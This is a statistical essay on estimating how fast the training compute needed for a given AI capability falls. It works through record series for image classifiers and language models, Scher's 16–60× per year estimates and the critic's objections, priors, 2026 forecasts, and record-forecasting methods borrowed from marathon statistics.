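| Standard deviation of a factor of 8 | −0.25 to 1.78 | 7 to no finite limit |

These ranges include only errors in compute and leave out other sources of uncertainty, such as the erratic timing of new ideas. The row for a factor of 2 suits the image series if the aim is to learn how much compute each network needs when trained sensibly. The rows for 4 and 8 are close to the "likely" and "speculative" grades in Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide, so six estimates of that quality would barely constrain the rate.

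In a full simulation, models can join and leave the list. With errors of a factor of 2, ShuffleNet v2 would fail to beat ShuffleNet in 43% of runs. The simulation also selects the lowest values twice, because errors in the real estimates already helped some models onto the list, and the simulation adds new errors and selects again. The simulated slopes therefore do not centre on the true rate. The shift in their median from the original 0.765 gives a rough idea of how strong the selection bias is.

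To avoid selecting twice, the analyst can start from an assumed true rate instead of the real estimates. For each assumed rate, the simulation repeatedly generates all sixteen candidates with errors, picks out the records and fits a line. The interval consists of every assumed rate for which the observed slope falls in the middle 95% of the simulated slopes. This method accounts for selection and can produce values lower than any in the data. It requires an explicit assumption about how far ordinary candidates lie above the best ones at any time.

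When several models share an error, an analyst should draw it once for all of them. If it is unclear which counting convention a source used, for example, the same factor of two should apply to every model from that source. Drawing it separately for each model would overstate the slope's uncertainty if the source covers the whole series, and understate it if the source covers only the early models.

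Some doubts are about specific training choices, and a direct calculation shows their effect better than a general error range. Changing two debatable epoch counts, by stopping AlexNet at epoch 62 and allowing EfficientNet seven epochs instead of four, would raise the halving time from 15.7 to 19.0 months, almost the upper end of the textbook interval.

### What a prior adds

With so few points, an analyst may want to add outside knowledge through a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before looking at the series. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data, and an interval taken from the resulting distribution is called a credible interval. If the prior and the estimate both follow bell curves, the combined slope is the average of the prior's mean and the estimated slope, each weighted by one over its variance.

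The table compares two analysts, one who expects about 0.5 halvings a year (a halving time of 24 months) and one who expects about 1.5 (8 months). Each expectation has a standard deviation of 0.25 halvings a year. For simplicity, the calculation treats the standard errors of the fitted slopes as exact.

| Expected before seeing the data | Combined with the textbook fit | Combined with the random walk |
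|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15.9 months (14 to 18) | 20 months (12 to 56) |
| 8 months | 15.1 months (13 to 17) | 10 months (7 to 14) |

If the errors are independent, the six records outweigh both priors and the analysts nearly agree. Under the random walk, the prior has 63% of the weight, so each analyst's estimate mostly reflects their own prior. Both analysts now have a finite interval, but a reader can't tell from either one that the data alone gave no upper limit.

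A prior that seems neutral can do the same. If an analyst rules out negative slopes and treats all positive slopes as equally plausible, the random-walk interval becomes 7 to 82 months. It has an upper limit only because this prior gives little weight to slopes near zero. Treating all halving times as equally plausible gives no usable answer, because the data fit a halving time of a thousand years about as well as one of a hundred years, and halving times have no upper bound.

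Priors are easier to defend when they come from other data. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also have more erratic costs, and they fitted a straight line and another curve to this relationship. At the image series' rate of improvement, the line gives a yearly variation of 0.63 halvings and the other curve gives 0.47, compared with the 0.87 estimated from the five steps. With these values, the random walk gives halving times of 10 to 37 months and 11 to 28 months, respectively. But Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, and most of their data are yearly costs of products, not records. Using their curves also assumes that AI training behaves like the chemicals and computer hardware in their collection, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty in that assumption.

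Some published intervals for language models rest even more directly on judgement. For example, Epoch AI's newsletter gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of 2 to 200 times.

### What an honest estimate reports

Anyone reporting an estimate should say what its interval covers. The uncertainty is about the steady rate that might lie behind the records, and using that rate to forecast adds more. The decline in the running minimum, the lowest compute so far to reach the score, has no sampling error if the list of candidates is complete and the compute values are right.

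The report should give the number of records and candidates, the period they cover, the halving time, and the slope with its interval. It should include at least one interval that assumes independent errors and one that assumes accumulating errors, because six points are too few to show which assumption is right. An analyst who uses a prior should state it and also show the result without it. The report should say if the upper limit on the halving time is infinite.

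For the image series, 13 to 19 months is too narrow as an overall range because it ignores selection and lasting surprises. The random walk's range of 7 months to infinity is probably too wide because it depends heavily on two networks released 11 weeks apart. The random walk without MobileNet, compute errors of a factor of 2, and the variation borrowed from other technologies all give ranges of roughly 10 to 30 months, or slightly more. That range is a judgement without an exact confidence level, but it describes the evidence more fairly than "16 months" alone. The agreement between the three methods is not independent confirmation, because they all use the same six records.

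## Record series for language models, 2023 to 2025

There are many more candidate language models than there were candidates in the image series, and an analyst can follow several targets at once. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). Scher reports that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, halving every two to three months. The record series behind these figures have one to eight records each, and most cover less than a year.

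### One line for each threshold

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. Scher used every multiple of 5 from 5 to 65 as a score threshold. For each threshold, Scher picked out the record series from the models that scored at least that much and fitted a line to it. The main analysis uses only the compute estimates that Epoch AI grades as confident or likely, with a few corrections by Scher.

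| Threshold | Candidates | Records | First to last record | Slope (powers of ten a year) | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 1.20 | 16 times |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.85 | 70 times |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 0.93 | 9 times |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 2.32 | 210 times |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 1.22 | 17 times |
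| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 1.22 | 16 times |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 0.32 | 2 times |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | September 2025 | none | none |

These slopes are not independent, because the same model can set records at several thresholds. A model that scores 42 is a candidate at all eight thresholds up to 40. GPT-4 is the first record at 5, 10, 15 and 20. The series for 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 all end on September 10, 2025, probably with the same model. One wrong compute value could therefore shift four or five slopes together.

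The median of Scher's twelve slopes is 1.21 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 16 a year. The weighted mean is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60. The weights are subjective, ranging from 5 to 9 for thresholds up to 45 and set to zero from 50 upwards, where no series has more than two records.

The weighted mean depends heavily on threshold 45, which has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the total. Without it, the mean falls from a 57-fold to a 25-fold reduction per year, while the median stays at about 16-fold. Averaging the yearly reductions instead of the slopes would give about 2,500-fold per year, and 99% of that would come from threshold 45.

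The median has a weakness of its own, which appears when the selection of compute estimates changes.

| Compute estimates included | Median (times a year) | Weighted mean (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 13 | 47 |
| Confident and likely | 16 | 57 |
| All | 70 | 55 |

Including every estimate produces extreme slopes at the four highest thresholds. The median rises to 70 because it weights all thresholds equally, while the weighted mean gives those four no weight.

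### How a few weeks turn into an enormous yearly rate

If compute falls by a factor of *r* in *m* months, the yearly factor is

r^(12/m).

If the compute value for one record is off by a factor of 2, the estimated yearly reduction factor is off by a factor of about 1.4 when the two records are two years apart, and by 2¹², or 4,096, when they are one month apart.

At threshold 45, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 330 in less than seven months, which extrapolates to the factor of 30,000 over a full year. The series starts with xAI's Grok 3, a very large model. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less compute. The two companies had made different choices about how much compute to use. As Scher points out, nobody had discovered an order of magnitude of algorithmic improvements in that week.

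When Epoch AI's speculative estimates are included, the result for threshold 50 becomes far more extreme. The compute needed falls by a factor of 2.65 × 10^16 a year, based on three records in nine weeks. The first is xAI's Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10^26 operations. Scher's published slopes imply that the next record, on August 5, used about 900 times less compute, and that the September record used only about 7% less than the August one. A fall of this size from one model to another is possible, but fitting a line to these records assumes that compute keeps falling at the same rate. At that rate, a year after Grok 4, the same score would take about 19 billion operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

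The August 5 record was probably gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released that day. Epoch AI estimates that the larger gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about nine times the number that would fit the slopes. GPT-5, which came out on August 7, used even more.

At threshold 65, GPT-5 enters the series between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That series gives an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of about two billion a year. Ho and colleagues had warned about the pair of Grok 4 and GPT-5 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold reduction as a monthly rate would give a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year.

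Epoch AI's table puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which makes the gap between the two models 7.6-fold instead of fivefold. A 7.6-fold fall over the 29 days between the releases is equivalent to a fall of about 120 billion times a year, roughly 500 times the other annual figure. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates "speculative", its least certain grade, so the entire difference between the two models could be error.

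Even if the estimates are right, the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is weak evidence of what anyone learned in that month, because the two models came from different strategies and happened to be released at about the same time. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and had applied it to a smaller model.

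### Leaving out one model and rebuilding the series

Scher's leave-one-out test is stricter than the one for the image records because it rebuilds the record series from all the remaining candidates each time it removes a record.

| Threshold | Slope with all models | Lowest slope with one record removed | Highest slope with one record removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 |
| 15 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
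| 25 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 |
| 45 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 |

All slopes are in powers of ten per year. At threshold 10, the yearly reduction in compute ranges from 1.15 times to ten million times. At threshold 25, it ranges from 50 to about 320 times.

The published slopes are enough to reconstruct the records at threshold 10. GPT-4 set the first in March 2023. A model released that July set the second with about 250 times less compute, and the third, set in April 2024, used about 10% less than the second. Without GPT-4, the fitted line connects two nearly equal values and is almost flat. If the third record is removed instead, the line follows the 250-fold drop over four months, which gives the slope of 7.

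The standard 95% interval for the slope of this three-point line is 1.8 ± 21 powers of ten a year, so the fit gives almost no information about the rate. The fit also leaves out the period after April 2024, although the data run to December 2025 and no later candidate used less compute. Over the whole period, compute fell by a factor of about 280, which averages to a factor of about 8 a year instead of 70.

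The jump at threshold 40 shows why the series has to be rebuilt. The first record at that threshold is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. Without R1, Grok 3 would probably become the first record four weeks later, and its huge compute would make the line steep. The slopes are 16 times a year at threshold 40 and 30,000 times a year at threshold 45, mainly because R1, which is fairly efficient, came out just before Grok 3 and scored above 40 but below 45.

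Scher concludes from the test that outliers are not the main driver of the fast rates, since the lowest slopes are often still high. For most thresholds, this conclusion holds for a single outlier. The test cannot detect errors that several records share, so a slope can be stable and still too steep. One of the influential records at threshold 25 is EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, and neither Scher nor critics of the analysis explain how it scored so well.

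### Wrong entries and missing models

In early versions of the analysis, Scher used Epoch AI's compute values without checking them and found that the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 200 a year. A few models with wrong compute values, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, had set that trend. Scher then examined the models that most affected the trend lines and corrected some of their values by hand.

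This check is better at catching entries that are far too low, because they set records and so attract attention. Nobody has a reason to look at an entry that is far too high, since it keeps its model out of the series. The errors that remain after the check may therefore hide some real records.

The start of each series is harder to correct. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and was probably the first model above 20, but weaker models had probably passed 5 before it. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate. The series for threshold 5 therefore begins with GPT-4, a model far larger than that score required, which exaggerates the later reduction in compute.

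Many companies keep the compute of their best models secret. In Scher's separate price data, which include such models, a model first scored 45 on December 5, 2024. The compute series for that threshold starts more than ten weeks later, with Grok 3. If the compute of OpenAI's o1 were public, o1 would come before Grok 3 in the series. It plausibly used less compute, and if so, Grok 3 would not have set a record.

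The estimate depends just as much on which developers are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* examined the lowest compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, in data that run to March 2025. That compute fell by a factor of 50 among ten major developers, and by a factor of close to 8,000 when small developers were included. The first model in the data to pass this score did so in January 2023. If the reductions took the whole period from then to March 2025, they equal factors of about 6 and 60 per year, respectively.

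The larger figure may be closer to the least compute anyone used, because it comes from a more complete list. But small developers' models vary more for reasons unrelated to general progress, and a record series includes only the most extreme of them. The study found that even among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

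### Training compute that moves elsewhere

Scher checked the trend against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. Compute fell 11-fold, or about 47-fold per year. This rate is consistent with the weighted mean, though Scher picked these two models partly because both were close to the lowest compute for their capability when they came out.

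The newer model is a reasoning model. It produced about 60 million tokens (pieces of text) on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the whole index cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. Scher also found that the two base models, before any training in reasoning, had very similar scores. This still shows progress, because the newer base model took far less compute to train, but part of the newer model's higher final score comes from the compute it used to answer.

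Counting only training compute is a minor problem for Scher, because answering costs are small compared with what a malicious user might be able to spend. Whether a model can do a dangerous task at all would matter more than how many tokens it needs. But for an analyst who wants the full cost of a capability, counting only training compute understates the cost of reasoning models.

Reasoning may also have brought a one-time gain in efficiency that fitting a short series would turn into a yearly rate. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks. At threshold 30, the fitted line falls by a factor of only about 7 over its whole length. If the later records there were reasoning models and the first was not, reasoning could account for the entire fall.

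Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also leaves some compute out of the count. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Scher counts distilled models because developers who are catching up will use existing models to help train new ones. This is reasonable for predicting when others can reproduce a capability, provided they have access to a suitable teacher model. It is less useful for estimating how much compute the first developer would have needed.

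Scher's compute values also mostly leave out post-training. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute for the vast majority of the models, but Grok 4 is an exception.

### The dispute over the method

In the comments on Scher's analysis, one critic argued that the result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and others can easily match such a model with less. The critic proposed estimating the catch-up rate separately for inefficient and efficient leaders, because a single average describes neither group.

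The critic's second objection was that the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. Scher's analyses had produced yearly reductions ranging from a factor of 1.15 to a factor of 2.65 × 10^16, and the method by construction cannot give a factor below 1.

In response to the first objection, Scher noted that Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at threshold 25, where another model has more influence. Grok 3 has a large influence at threshold 45, but the slope is still 3.5 powers of ten without it. Neither model sets a record at thresholds 30, 35 or 40, which still give estimates of 16 to 26 times a year. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median remained at 16.

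The critic accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong, but still thought the weighted mean had changed a lot for the loss of two data points, and effectively of only one, Grok 3. The critic therefore preferred the median. The objection about reliability also stood, because the results were still sensitive to choices that should not matter much.

The critic thought the estimate was probably too high because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, benchmark questions leak into training data over time, and later models are more likely to use reasoning. The critic still found 16 to 26 times a year reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, for the fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score, and agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in any particular number from the method, and gave an overall estimate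 of 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

By the end, the two disagreed much less about the rate than about how much the lines had contributed to it. The critic was right that the method doesn't give a single dependable number. But the middle of the distribution held up when the suspect models were removed, and it is higher than the older estimate of about 3 times a year, which covered only pretraining up to 2023.

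### The same method with different scores

Ho and colleagues had tried record series a few weeks earlier, using their own capability scores. They put this analysis in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. They considered only models within a capability range 0.3 units wide, rather than all models above a threshold, so a model that did much better than the target was excluded. They fitted a line only if a range had at least three records.

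Estimates from ten overlapping score ranges had the compute needed for a fixed score falling by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of 10. The range from 1.3 to 1.6 gave a factor of 300, while the range from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10. At the average pace of the most capable models, 0.55 units a year, that shift of 0.1 corresponds to about two months of progress.

Their main method does not depend on records. It describes each model's capability as

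C = k ln F + b,

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much additional compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by

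e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a great deal. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Scher objected that this method rests on only twelve models, fewer than in the record series that Ho and colleagues had rejected. The critic replied that the main problem with record series was the width of their results, not the number of models.

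Ho and colleagues also tried several other versions of the analysis:

| Approach | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Main method, models with the highest *b* | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| Main method, with distilled models included | 5 times |
| *k* estimated from all models, most capable models | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) |
| *k* estimated from all models, models with the highest *b* | 3.5 times (2.6 to 4.8) |
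| One regression on compute and release date | 20 times (7 to 40) |
| Record series | 10 times (2 to 400) |

Estimating *k* from all models makes *k* too high and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute. This correlation also makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods in the regression on compute and date.

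Another check held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, which converts to about an 11-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score if *k* is 0.168. This is close to the median of the record series, but the two estimates use many of the same models and scores.

Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error ranges of the estimates Ho collected together spanned 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho treated the estimates of 30,000, at Scher's threshold of 45, and 5¹², from GPT-5 and Grok 4, as obvious outliers and looked at the medians instead, but reported trusting the method less because of such results.

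Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a fixed score falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. One reason to believe progress is fast is that different methods all give reductions of several-fold a year. Another is that gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Ho inferred a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from this comparison.

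Ho also found the figure of 10 per year hard to explain. It would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' architectures are not that different. Ho suspects that better training data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the gain. If so, the lines measure a real gain, but it is misleading to call it "algorithmic progress".

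### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and the critic each turned their views into a forecast of the least training compute used by any model that would reach 65 on the index by September 29, 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 and used 3.8 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (operations) | 80% range | Implied reduction in one year |
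|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 times |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13 times |

The two central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6. Even a confident compute estimate can be wrong by a factor of three, so the result was unlikely to show which forecast was closer, though it could have shown whether both were too optimistic.

As of early December 2026, neither forecaster appears to have published an outcome, and the index has changed what it measures since they made their predictions. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, which dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, VentureBeat reported. The highest score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 on the new one, according to The Decoder.

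In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index again, replacing or removing several tests and giving more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. The top score was then 60, and the best models with downloadable weights scored 44. On August 6, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 63, so no model, whatever its compute, had reached 65 on that version. By September the index was at version 4.3, with two more tests replaced.

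Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public collection of model data, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Taking the forecasts literally would therefore mean comparing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 65.9 with a 65 that is much harder to reach. Settling them as intended would require testing the small models of 2026 on the 2025 version of the index and knowing their training compute, which Epoch AI's table leaves blank for many 2026 models.

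In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, only one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active for every token and Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which is above both forecasters' 80% ranges. The model may also be much better than it needed to be to score 65 on the old index, so a smaller model, or one trained on less data, could have reached that score.

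### The estimates that later work uses

Later publications mostly reuse these figures and older ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reduction of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses a halving time of 8.4 months for language-model pretraining (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to 2.7 times a year. That estimate comes from data that end in 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5 times a year from a model of how compute affects the length of tasks AI can do.

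*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Its concern is that if rules apply only to training runs above a set amount of compute, efficiency gains would let developers build the same dangerous models below that limit. At 3 times a year, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 25 months, and at 60 times a year in less than 7.

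The two ends of this range measure different things. The low end, 3, comes from a statistical model of pretraining over a decade. The high end, 60, is Scher's weighted mean, which includes distillation and reasoning and would be 25 without threshold 45. The medians of 10 and 16 from the two sets of record series are better starting points than either end for estimating when others can reproduce an existing capability, although the two sets share many models and much of their compute data.

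## Estimating the trend from more data than the records

Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen image classifiers, but the line through their record series uses only six of them. The other ten can also help estimate the trend.

### Years without a record

In 1988 the statistician Richard Smith published a method for forecasting sports records that also uses the years in which nobody broke one. The analyst enters the exact best performance for each record year and, for every other year, only the fact that the best performance was no better than the standing record. The analyst then finds the trend that makes this whole history most probable.

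To apply it to compute, let *r* be the logarithm (to base 2) of the running minimum at the end of year *t*, and let the trend be *a* − *ht* as before. The likelihood is

L = ∏ f(r − a + ht) over record years × ∏ S(r − a + ht) over the other years.

Here *f* is the density of the noise and *S(x)* is the chance that the noise is greater than *x*. The analyst chooses the height, the slope and the size of the noise that make *L* as large as possible. A steep trend should keep producing records, so a long quiet stretch makes *S* small and counts against it. With Gumbel noise of width *b*, both functions are simple:

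S(x) = exp(−e^(x/b)) and f(x) = (1/b) e^(x/b) S(x).

The image series has five record years, because MobileNet and ShuffleNet both came out in 2017 and only ShuffleNet was the best of its year. In 2015 and 2016, the best new candidates, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, did not beat GoogLeNet's 0.71 teraflop/s-days. The table shows three separate maximum-likelihood fits, which assume normal noise and use the dates of the yearly best models.

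| Data used | Halving time (months) | Estimated noise (halvings) |
|---|---|---|
| Five record years | 15.5 | 0.19 |
| The same, with 2015 and 2016 known only to be no better than 0.71 | 15.1 | 0.56 |
| The same, with the actual values for 2015 and 2016 | 15.0 | 0.61 |

Adding the two years without a record hardly changes the estimated slope, because they fall near the middle of the series, but it triples the estimated noise. Including their actual values widens the textbook 95% interval for the halving time from 13–19 months, based on the six records alone, to 11–25 months. The noise estimate is almost the same if we know only that those two years produced no record.

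The method needs a reliable list of failed attempts. None of the sixteen candidates dates from 2013, so the fits above leave out that year. Counting it as a year in which nobody could beat AlexNet would raise the early end of the line and make the estimated trend too steep.

The method also has to allow for a changing number of candidates, which is easy with Gumbel noise. The best of *n* equally good models has the same distribution as a single model, shifted down by *b* ln *n*, so the analyst can subtract that amount from the trend in each year.

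### A forecast for the marathon

A 2014 article in the statistics magazine Significance used Smith's method to forecast men's marathon times. It fitted a straight line with Gumbel noise to the best speed in each of the 27 years from 1988 to 2014, a period with ten world records. The article predicted that the best time of the year would probably fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the world record might do so a few years earlier.

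Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London on April 26, 2026, taking 65 seconds off the record, according to Michigan Public's *Kenya's Sabastian Sawe is first person to run sub-2-hour marathon* (2026). That was four years before the forecast range began, though it fits the looser remark about the world record. The record was 2:02:57 when the forecast article appeared. To reach two hours between 2030 and 2037, it had to fall by 8 to 11 seconds a year, but it fell by about 18.

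NBC Sports (2026) credits better shoes with part of the improvement since 2018. A straight line fitted to data up to 2014 cannot predict such a change, however well the method accounts for years without a record. A new architecture could make a compute forecast wrong in the same way. One forecast is not enough to judge the method, but this one missed in the direction we would expect if the trend had become steeper.

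### The best few models at each date

A softer frontier replaces the single lowest estimate at each date with a summary of several low ones, so that one bad estimate distorts the trend less. The simplest version averages the lowest few estimates. Another uses a low quantile, such as the 25th percentile of the candidates.

Economists have a similar problem when they compare firms with the most efficient ones in an industry, because a few extreme firms can determine the whole frontier. In 2002 Cazals, Florens and Simar proposed the order-*m* frontier, which for compute is the expected lowest value among *m* models drawn at random. The analyst can calculate it by averaging the minimum over every group of *m* models. The *i*-th lowest of *n* values is the minimum in C(n − i, m − 1) of the C(n, m) groups, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* from *n*, and that share of the groups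 is its weight in the average. With eight models and *m* = 3, the lowest value gets a weight of 21/56, or 0.375, and the second lowest gets 15/56.

The table compares these summaries for models that all need the same compute, with normal noise of a factor of two. Distances are in halvings.

| Summary | Expected distance below the true value, 8 models | Standard deviation, 8 models | Expected distance below the true value, 16 models |
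|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1.42 | 0.61 | 1.77 |
| Average of the best three | 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Average of the lowest quarter | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Order-3 frontier | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Average of all | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

All the softer summaries are less biased than the minimum and vary less. But bias affects the slope only if it changes as the number of candidates grows. If that number doubles from 8 to 16, the lowest estimate falls by 0.34 halvings even without any progress. The average of the best three falls more, by 0.43, because three models are a smaller share of sixteen than of eight. The lowest quarter falls by only 0.06, and the order-3 frontier does not change.

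The quantile and the order-*m* frontier have a different weakness when the candidates are not equally good. Suppose eight very large models join the original eight. The lowest quarter now consists of the best four of the original models instead of the best two, and its average rises by 0.41 halvings. The compute needed appears to have grown by a third, although nobody's methods got worse. This happens constantly in Scher's language-model data, because a model of any size counts as a candidate once it scores above the threshold. Restricting candidates to a narrow range of scores helps, but leaves fewer of them.

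Mabe and Smith (2026), in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, avoid choosing one summary and instead model the *r* best results of each year together. If the results are *z*₁ ≤ *z*₂ ≤ … ≤ *zᵣ*, the Gumbel version of their density is

exp(−e^((zᵣ − μ)/σ)) × ∏ (1/σ) e^((zₖ − μ)/σ),

with the product over all *r* results. The trend enters through μ, which changes from year to year, and the formula allows for the fact that these are the best results and not typical ones.

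Mabe and Smith applied this to the women's times at the Chicago Marathon since 1998, to test whether Ruth Chepngetich's winning time of under 130 minutes in 2024 was implausibly fast. They fitted a straight trend to the ten best times of each earlier year and put the chance of such a time at 1.1%. Letting the slope change in 2016, just before a new kind of racing shoe came out, raised the chance to 25%. Moving the change to 2013 gave 6.9%, and moving it to 2010 gave 5.7%.

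With the straight trend, using the best five or twenty times from each year instead of the best ten gave chances between 0.4% and 1.4%. The assumed shape of the trend mattered more than the number of results used per year. The formula is also an approximation for the best few results from a large field. Chicago has a large field, but Hernandez and Brown had at most four candidates in any year.

### Fitting every model

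The next step is to model all results, including ordinary ones. Stephenson and Tawn did this for athletics in 2013, according to the survey in *How much can a human being lift?* (2026). Such a model can still forecast records. If each of *N* new results has probability *F* of beating the record, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ, a simple case of the formula in *Comparing and Forecasting Performances in Different Events of Athletics* (2014). If *F* is 10%, the chance of a new record is 27% with three new models and 96% with thirty.

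For AI models, the analyst fits an equation that predicts the score from compute, date and usually the amount of training data. A model that scores far above the target can then stay in the analysis, because the equation allows for its higher score. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, starting from a list of 124 computer vision models. Their equation for top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

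*C* stands for effective compute and *D* for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With their estimates filled in,

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data),

where compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. They also added random error on a transformed accuracy scale.

A year of progress raises *C* by 0.159, and multiplying compute by *e* raises it by 0.154. The halving time is therefore 12 × ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 8.1 months. The published figure, 8.95 months with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40, is the mean of the bootstrap results. It may be higher because a few very long halving times can easily raise a mean of ratios.

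Even with so many models, the data only weakly determined the equation, and Erdil and Besiroglu needed priors to keep the data coefficients realistic. In 2 to 5% of bootstrap samples, depending on the version of the model, the fit produced quite different coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress, and warned that their results are not evidence that the rate was constant.

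They do not explain how they calculated their halving times for different accuracy targets. The equations above nearly reproduce four of the five values if the year is 2017 and the training set is ImageNet. The last column shows the results of this separate calculation.

| Top-1 accuracy target | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated for 2017 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
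| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

In this model, limited data puts a ceiling on accuracy. For ImageNet alone, the ceiling is σ(D), which was 86.7% in 2017 and does not reach 88% until about 2023. Near the ceiling, more compute hardly helps, so using data slightly better saves an enormous amount of compute. This is why the halving time is so much shorter for the hardest target.

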